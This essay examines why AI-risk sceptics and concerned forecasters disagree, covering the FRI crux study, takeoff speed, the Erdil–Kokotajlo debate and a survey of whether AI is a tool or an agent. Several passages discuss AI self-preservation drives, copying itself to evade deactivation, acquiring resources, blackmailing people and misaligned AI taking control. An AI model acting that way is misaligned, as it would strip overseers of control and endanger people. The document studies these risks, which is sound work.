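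Assuming that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of one by 2100 is the chance that powerful AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes one before 2100. Dividing each group's final forecast for catastrophe by its forecast for the arrival of powerful AI therefore gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the group thinks powerful AI would be.

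| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Implied chance of catastrophe by 2100 if powerful AI arrives | 0.13% | 23% |

The median sceptic gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving this century. Convincing that sceptic that arrival is certain would raise their risk forecast only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Persuading them to adopt the concerned group's view of what happens after arrival would raise it to about 20%, even if they still put the chance of arrival at 90%. Likewise, a concerned person who accepted the sceptics' view of what follows would drop from 20% to about 0.12% without changing their mind about arrival.

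The median forecasts of catastrophe and of arrival may come from different people, so dividing one by the other may not give any one person's opinion. The conclusion about certainty doesn't depend on these quotients, because anyone who already gives arrival a 90% chance can raise their estimate of the risk by at most a ninth by becoming certain that it will arrive.

A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't show when in the century powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it in 2095 is considering only five years in which it could cause a catastrophe, so they could give a very low risk by 2100 even if they think the technology is extremely dangerous. Persuading them to expect it in 2030 would add 65 years of exposure and might raise their forecast a great deal. The sceptics' 0.13% therefore depends on both how dangerous they think powerful AI is and how long they expect people to live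 with it before 2100. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James (all participants' names are aliases), said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, perhaps because of its cost or because people agreed to hold it back. The concerned group gave this only a 4% chance. A campaigner who convinces a sceptic that powerful AI will exist may therefore still have to convince them that it will be widely used.

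### What could change their minds by 2030

Another of the four explanations was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be "yes" and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it was. The organisers then calculated what that forecast would have to be if the answer was "no".

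They ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if the person is unsure of the answer and would change their forecast substantially on hearing it. Even a question about a terrifying event scores badly if the person is almost sure the event won't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The numbers are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% comes to 20%.

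When an answer moves a forecast from *p* to *q*, the information gained is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With logarithms to base 10, Alice gains 0.00797 from a "yes" and 0.00267 from a "no". Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. By the same formula, learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would give her 0.217. Her question therefore provides about 2% of the information that certainty would, similar to the best questions for the concerned group as a whole. When each participant could pick their own best question, the median rose to about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

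A question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. The organisers measured this convergence separately, and the question that scored best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair.

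| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and a "no" by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the project's logarithmic measure, answering the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, but the expected gap shrinks because a "no" is more likely and would make Yael worry a little less.

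Arithmetic partly explains why no question did much better. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of the two forecasts she might hold in 2030, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If Blake agreed with her about the chance of a "yes", the expected gap between them would not change. A question can be expected to bring two people much closer only if they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean.

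Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, one who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. They differ because one thinks such growth has a 1% chance and the other thinks 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove almost all of their disagreement. If expectations about AI's progress over the next few years were the main source of disagreement, the answer to at least one question in the project should have done the same for the median pair, and none came close. The effect was larger for a few pairs. For example, the answer to the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Riley, who was concerned, and Flint, a sceptic.

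Questions about AI's capabilities did especially little to change sceptics' forecasts. Both groups thought AI would probably be able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably by 2030 (70% for the sceptics, 65% for the concerned), and the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not it could. Sceptics thought there was a 20% chance that AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group thought there was a 10% chance. Their answers implied that such a solution would leave the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%.

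Sceptics said that evidence of danger would affect them more. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1% if METR reached the conclusion described above, or to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But the median sceptic gave the METR conclusion a 1% chance and the disasters a 0.25% chance, so neither counted for much in the rankings.

People may be bad at predicting how they will react to events. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because of politicians' interest in AI. They also answered the question about growing disasters twice. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour, they said it would fall to 17%. Each group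 had only 11 people, so the ranking of most questions was largely due to chance, although the top few kept their places when the organisers resampled the data.

One of the more reliable results was that, for each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would go to 1% if the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament came to give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them. A sceptic called Gus wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me."

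This need not be conformity. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation. Even if they are right, a respected superforecaster's change of mind could do more to persuade others than the same argument from an alignment researcher.

### Where their futures diverge

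The groups' longer-run expectations explained more of their disagreement about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements: how soon AI will far exceed people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

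The first reason is that the two groups have different timelines for a much later stage than powerful AI, when AI replaces people as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The organisers asked when this would happen, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said never. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars, and thought AI would need much better robots before it could control physical resources. Concerned participants answered that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without a body could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

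Sceptics accepted that an AI might have dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect it. Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek to wipe people out, and suspected other sceptics would find this high. Gus still put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.5%, because many other things would also have to go wrong. Stella, who was concerned about AI risk, argued that someone would eventually give a highly capable AI a goal without limits, and that AI systems kept safe by restricting what they can do would be too weak to stop it.

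The difficulty of killing everyone affected the sceptics' forecasts less than their emphasis on it suggests. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would not require reaching survivors in remote places. The sceptics' median forecast rose only to 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

Society's response is the only one of these four subjects where real events clearly changed people's minds during the project. The three concerned participants who credited politicians and the public had become more hopeful about people without learning anything new about machines.

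The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters: the loss of half the world's population, or misery so widespread that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10.

| Chance that AI leads to at least one severe outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
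| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

This agreement is real but limited, because the sceptics were not predicting the same disaster at a later date. For this century, they thought misery caused by people misusing AI, for example to run a worldwide surveillance state, was far more likely than extinction. They gave it a 4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 2%. Also, nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over a thousand years, and most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. Still, the figures suggest that many sceptics would listen to a warning about severe harm from AI if it did not depend on extinction by 2100.

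Some of the sceptics already found their own estimates alarming. Gus called a 1% risk "a high risk", and Blake wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance. Someone campaigning for a policy may not need to persuade people like Gus and Blake to raise their estimates towards 20%.

### Whether to trust a long argument

The last explanation was that the groups differ about more than AI. Sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. Concerned participants tended to start from an earlier case in which a more intelligent species arrived, when humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or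 that people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

This difference also shows up in their other forecasts. The concerned group gave a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and life would be excellent, with people in the median country rating their lives above 8 out of 10. The sceptics gave this a 13.5% chance. The concerned group expected AI to transform the world for better or worse, while the sceptics doubted it would do either.

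It also affects how people calculate the risk. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned people listed the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four such things, each with a 50% chance. If extinction requires all four, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires all four, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Two people can be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

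A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why eight weeks of discussion could not resolve the disagreement. It shows, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with identical beliefs, know each other's current estimates and know that everyone involved is rational. The 22 participants knew each other's estimates well, but they had started from different beliefs about how the world works, and neither group had much confidence in the other's reasoning.

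Participants disagreed most sharply about theoretical arguments with several steps. Concerned participants were willing to rely on them, but sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future. Blake compared the case for AI risk to past warnings about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug, which had also sounded well reasoned to many people at the time.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether the sceptics' distrust of long arguments was justified. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the groups differed because of the positions they had to defend. Nothing like superintelligence has ever existed, so a sceptic can point to history, while a concerned person has to explain why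 the future will be different, which takes several steps.

Another commenter agreed with this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned group's case. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. The commenter also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter added that many arguments in philosophy convince the people who make them and hardly anyone else.

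Distrust of long arguments is a sound general habit, because any step can be wrong and someone who has spent years on an argument is badly placed to notice. But it can't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.12%. If the concerned group's reasoning is right, the risk is about 20%, so a sceptic who gave that reasoning even a one-in-twenty chance of being right would have to put the risk at 1% or more. A figure of 0.12% means giving it less than a 1% chance, which requires a good deal of confidence in some other account of what will happen. Concerned people face a similar problem, since someone who gave the sceptics an even chance of being right would drop from 20% to about 10%.

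A sceptic could reply that anyone can invent an argument for disaster, and that giving each a one-in-twenty chance would leave no time to worry about anything else. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence before raising an estimate of the risk, but it is weaker against an argument that has survived eight weeks of criticism from people chosen to disagree with it, although this is easier when events have not yet tested any of the argument's steps. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether people who trust long arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, and whether they make better or worse forecasts as a result.

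## How fast the world changes after it arrives

Ajeya Cotra, who assesses risks at METR and used to lead Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety, thinks the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines". In an essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that ten years ago people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Many sceptics now expect it within five or ten years, and some think it is already here. Cotra suspects that they expect a very slow takeoff, meaning that AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world after AGI arrives. If she is right, campaigners who argue that AGI is near are making a point many sceptics already accept.

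### Cotra's yardstick

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms too vague and prefers to measure how fast physical technology improves. She defines one year of progress as how much scientists and engineers improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in an average year over the last 20 years. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress these fields would make in each calendar year after that.

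Giving everyone the same arrival date sets aside their disagreement about timing. Cotra admits this is a little artificial, because people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect a later arrival too.

Believers in a fast takeoff think that AI able to do all AI research would start the feedback loop of self-improvement that Good described in 1965, and become vastly superhuman within months. They expect physical technology to hardly change in that time. The AI would then need only months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries, such as machines that build objects molecule by molecule.

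People who expect what Cotra calls a "slow" takeoff also believe in this feedback loop, but think it needs physical work as well as software. In their view, AI would have to automate the production of chips and chipmaking machines before progress accelerated sharply. They expect progress in physical technology to speed up noticeably before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, but they still think the world would become unrecognisable within years.

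Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI might speed up research modestly, or only maintain its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

### What the answer changes

Cotra argues that people disagree about military power, extinction and whether to slow AI down because they disagree about this one number. The figures below are invented to show how. They keep the pace constant, although in both of her takeoff scenarios it would keep rising.

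| | No takeoff | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of progress per calendar year | 1.2 | 10 | 200 |
| Progress made during a six-month lead | 7 months | 5 years | 100 years |
| Time in which a century of progress arrives | 83 years | 10 years | 6 months |

A country with weapons a century ahead of everyone else's could probably impose its will on them, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, but a country seven months ahead could not. This comparison assumes that the leader keeps its lead, though a rival might steal the AI instead of building it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns that China could do this in the middle of an intelligence explosion unless the American labs secure their systems first. A fast takeoff makes a lead more valuable, which gives rivals more reason to steal the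 AI.

Cotra's example for extinction is an AI that can easily design a plague to kill everyone and can also build machines that let it survive without people. The second ability matters because an AI that still needed people to run power stations and repair chip factories would lose that support by killing them. Someone who expects no takeoff doubts that AI will acquire either ability soon. But the yardstick measures only what AI could do, not whether it would want to. A terrorist also would not need centuries of new technology to cause a terrible epidemic.

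The case for slowing down depends even more directly on the pace of change. If technology has just jumped to the level people would otherwise have reached in 2100, and is about to jump to the level of 2200, a year or two to adjust in between could be extremely valuable. But if progress is only 20% faster than usual, a delay mostly postpones useful technology such as better batteries.

People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world may want roughly the same thing. In a conversation with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra says that many of the more reasonable people who want to accelerate AI think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe think AI could overturn society in anywhere from a week to five years, and would like to stretch that to ten. Arguing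 that AI should arrive at a manageable pace would not change either group's mind, because both already agree.

### A thousandfold disagreement

Wiblin put numbers on the range of opinion in that interview, which took place in October 2025. Some well-informed people think AGI will add about 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, and others think growth will peak at 1,000% a year or more. Wiblin called this a hundredfold, thousandfold or ten-thousandfold disagreement, and used 1,000 in the headline of the summary. The multiple depends on which figures are compared. If growth is normally 2%, the low estimate raises it to 2.3%, and 1,000% is about 430 times that. An economy growing at 1,000% a year becomes eleven times as large in one year, which would take about 105 years at 2.3%.

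Cotra says the people who expect the most acceleration are also much more likely to be worried. This is her impression from years of conversations, not a survey result. Most people on both sides have heard each other's reasons, and she offers an explanation for why they still disagree.

People who expect slow change point to the last 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Those economies acquired electricity, radio, television, computers and the internet in that time, and none of these produced a visible jump in growth. On this view, new inventions keep growth at 2%, and AI is the next such invention.

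People who expect fast change point to the last 10,000 years. Economic growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year. An economy growing at that rate takes about 700 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. They explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could start, and 2% would be no more of a natural limit than 0.1% was. Their opponents think estimates of ancient growth are too shaky to support this argument, though both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution sped growth up.

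Each group also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. People who expect slow change have heard predictions of a revolution before, and they may find a story about self-building robots plausible but still assume it leaves out some obstacle. Those who expect fast change think their opponents always assume obstacles, and that the specific ones they name turn out to be weak. Detailed scenarios are therefore a poor way to persuade someone who thinks such scenarios always leave out the difficulties, and adding more detail doesn't help.

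Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Cotra sat on a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they retreated from the definition and said that in a sense AGI already existed. People who use the term this loosely can see that little has changed and conclude that AGI is harmless, so telling them it will arrive soon may even reassure them.

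Economic growth is a confusing measure. A reader of Wiblin's summary pointed out that when AI makes something almost free, as it has with pictures, that thing adds almost nothing to gross domestic product, however much is produced. The reader suspected that many economists would accept that energy use could rise a thousandfold if AI made nuclear fusion work, but not that measured output could. Cotra's measure avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer it when talking to an economist.

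### The case for slow change

The best-known argument against a sudden transformation comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They class electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean trivial, and they object to being called AI sceptics. But they reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

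They explain the mechanism further in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A model's new ability has to be turned into a usable product. Users then have to learn what to do with it, and after that organisations, rules and laws may have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the hardest to predict because it often requires people to act together. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems this causes, and a cleverer computer would not fix that.

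Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss AI improving itself, which surprised one of their critics, the writer Scott Alexander. They leave it out because they think the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Proving to them that self-improvement works would therefore not answer their argument. Better evidence against it would be an industry with strict rules and old equipment that AI transformed in a couple of years.

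They also hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. Cotra disagrees, because a company could keep its best system private and use it to build better ones, so that the danger grew before anyone outside had adopted anything. Adoption could also speed up, since part of the delay comes from people learning to use a tool, and an AI that could run a whole company by itself would need less help from them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

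Tom Reed (2026) makes a different argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, one that applies even inside the company. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly make it good at everything else, because people and machines get good at what they practise. For most valuable tasks, AI companies have plenty of text describing the work but no record of anyone doing it, so training on that text is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Software is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

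Reed argues that learning more from less data would not help where there is no data, and that simulation would not help either. An AI shut in a data centre could not tell whether its simulated customers, voters or enemies behaved like real ones, because some of the information doesn't exist until real people make their choices. It would keep getting better at its own tests, which is what the title refers to. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed cites a coding benchmark on which the projects' human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader passed. To become generally superintelligent, AI would have to do many kinds of work in the real world, slowly, expensively and in public.

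The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this kind of objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues that some tests do measure general ability, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Methods also carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images as well. This is a decent reply to the claim that a closed laboratory would have nothing useful to aim at. It is weaker against Reed's point about missing information, because an AI that learns quickly from experience still needs that experience. Reed rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, but he still thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

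The need to run experiments could also slow AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the most explosive kind of growth, which heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to get than recent economic models imply. It requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build: 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 24 months. But if training and testing always take at least three months, capability ends up doubling every three months. That is still a sixteenfold increase each year, so a bottleneck can rule out the most extreme scenario and still leave one that would alarm most people.

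### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds a moderate position. In spring 2025, he and a colleague said on Patel's podcast that AGI was three decades away. Erdil returned in November 2026 to debate Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

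Erdil traced most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the next until ten years of progress take about six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and thought that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, misaligned AI would probably be in charge within a couple of years.

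They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough to need a serious plan. Kokotajlo's probability cannot exceed 100% and Erdil's is at least 10%, so this disagreement alone could make their estimates of the danger differ by at most a factor of ten. Another crux Patel named in the same debate was how well AI systems would treat people once the systems far outnumbered and outthought them, and whether it is any guide that current systems seem fairly nice.

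Many sceptics are much more doubtful than Erdil. Someone who gives a rapid takeoff a one-in-a-thousand chance could differ from Kokotajlo by a factor of more than 500 on speed alone.

### What 2026 did and did not settle

Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that other major proofs by AI followed within days. These proofs make it hard to maintain that AI cannot do original intellectual work of the highest order, so sceptics who relied on that claim need a different argument.

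The proofs are much weaker evidence about Cotra's yardstick. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, so an AI's work can be checked without waiting for real-world results. Reed's argument allows for fast progress in such fields. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stall. Patel, who argues for the other side, concedes that AI can solve the most famous problems in mathematics but still can't replace a video editor.

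The lack of a revolution in batteries or spacecraft is weaker evidence about AI takeoff than it seems. People who expect no takeoff would predict it, but so would people who expect a fast one, because they think physical technology will barely change until after AI becomes superhuman. Only a "slow" takeoff implies early physical signs. The two groups that disagree most therefore expect the world to look much the same until shortly before a fast takeoff would change it.

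Cotra wants to break this deadlock by measuring output in the places that have adopted AI most thoroughly. A solar panel factory, for instance, might find that it can make panels faster or better. Above all, she wants to track the whole chain from software to chips to the machines that make chips, because she expects the sharpest acceleration when AI can run all of it. Erdil offers a smaller test, predicting that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If that happens, it would weaken the argument from physical bottlenecks, though running a chip factory is much harder than folding laundry.

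### Whether this is a timeline argument

Cotra is plainly right in one sense, because "When will AI transform the physical world?" is a question about a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force in events was 2450, and the concerned participants' was 2045. For people with a weak definition of AGI, the disagreement is about timelines in the ordinary sense. They expect something they call AGI next year, but think it will be much longer before AI can do everything people do. Cotra notes that this makes their takeoff look longer than it is.

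For everyone else, takeoff speed is a separate premise from timelines, because it is about how long the change takes rather than when it happens. Suppose two people expect AI to have transformed the world by 2060. One expects AGI in 2030 and 30 years of gradual change, and the other expects AGI in 2058 and two years of upheaval. Only the first thinks people will have decades to study powerful AI and correct their mistakes.

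Some people want a shorter timeline to AGI in order to get a slower takeoff, a position that would be impossible to state if one word covered both. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning behind a version of this view held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Building AGI early may be safer because fewer companies are involved and there is less spare computing power to feed a sudden jump. Time during takeoff might also be worth more than time beforehand, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems. One reader guessed that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months later on, and another valued alignment research time during takeoff at ten times as much. If both were right, the pause would lose more than it gained. Other readers doubted that any company could choose a slow takeoff.

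Cotra's thesis also leaves out people who expect rapid change and do not fear it. Suppose one sceptic gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance and thinks it would end in catastrophe 90% of the time. Another gives it a 90% chance but thinks alignment would fail only 1% of the time. Both put the risk at 0.9%. An argument that raised the first sceptic's probability of a fast takeoff to 90% would raise their estimate of the risk to 81%. Convincing the second that a fast takeoff was certain would raise theirs only to 1%.

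Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is impossible or incoherent, depending on the definition, so they are not sceptics of the second kind. But in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they treat the economic and safety cases as largely separate, and say a reader can accept one without the other. The safety case is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard.

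Experts who take superintelligence seriously also disagree sharply about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated it at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records that they began by each stating beliefs while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence, Irving raised his hand high.

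A fast takeoff makes optimism about alignment harder to defend because it leaves so little time. Cotra thinks AI that nobody can control may arrive a year or less after AI automates AI research. In Patel's interview, Christiano didn't give any current approach to alignment better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control on its own, and he hoped that AI systems would find the solution during the takeoff. Sceptics who expect slow change can assume that somebody will eventually solve the problem, but those who accept a fast takeoff have to believe that the solution is nearly ready or that AI will finish it within months.

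## Whether AI is a tool or an agent

Some sceptics accept that AI could change the world quickly but aren't alarmed, because they think of it as a tool. A tool may fail to do what its user wants, but it has no plans of its own. Many people who are concerned about AI risk expect advanced AI to be an agent, which would pursue goals over time and choose its own ways of reaching them, including ways nobody intended. Sceptics who are confident that AI will act only when instructed have little reason to care whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060.

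Calling AI a "tool" can mean that it will have no goals at all. One expert who answered a survey by Field wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". It can also mean that AI will pursue goals that people choose, which is closer to LeCun's view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he thinks they will remain a tool for scientists "for a long time". He compares them to research assistants who may be cleverer than their professor but still take direction.

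The systems LeCun wants to build would take a desired state of the world and plan a sequence of actions to reach it. A person would pick the goal, so he can fairly call them tools. But calling them tools does not answer the instrumental convergence argument, which is about machines that plan how to reach a goal, whoever picked it.

### What 111 experts believed

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and members of ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from ERA:AI. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

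To write the questions, Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 interviews that Gates had conducted, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
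| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
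| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who thought AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

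The clusters are groups of opinions and don't divide the respondents into two camps. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. The links between opinions are also fairly weak. Field connected two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

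The averages suggest that safety researchers and academics disagreed more about control than about goals. They were about a third of a point apart on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, and half a point apart on whether AIs will be tools without goals. They were more than a point and a half apart on whether people can always turn an AI off. An academic may therefore expect advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives but think that people will still be able to turn it off.

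These group figures are not very reliable. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, and the industry averages appear to come from 14. If one safety researcher changed an answer by two points, the group's average would move by almost 0.3.

The word "timelines" is also easy to misunderstand here, because the study asked when people *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and not when they will. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but wishes that nobody would build it would answer "never". Field's finding that people with the tool view prefer "shorter AGI timelines" therefore doesn't show that those who expect AGI soon worry less. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who see little danger in a technology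 naturally want it sooner.

Of the nine statements, the closest to a forecast is that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a view about when AGI will arrive with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and wants to prepare now would disagree with it. The survey therefore can't show whether expecting AGI soon makes experts more worried.

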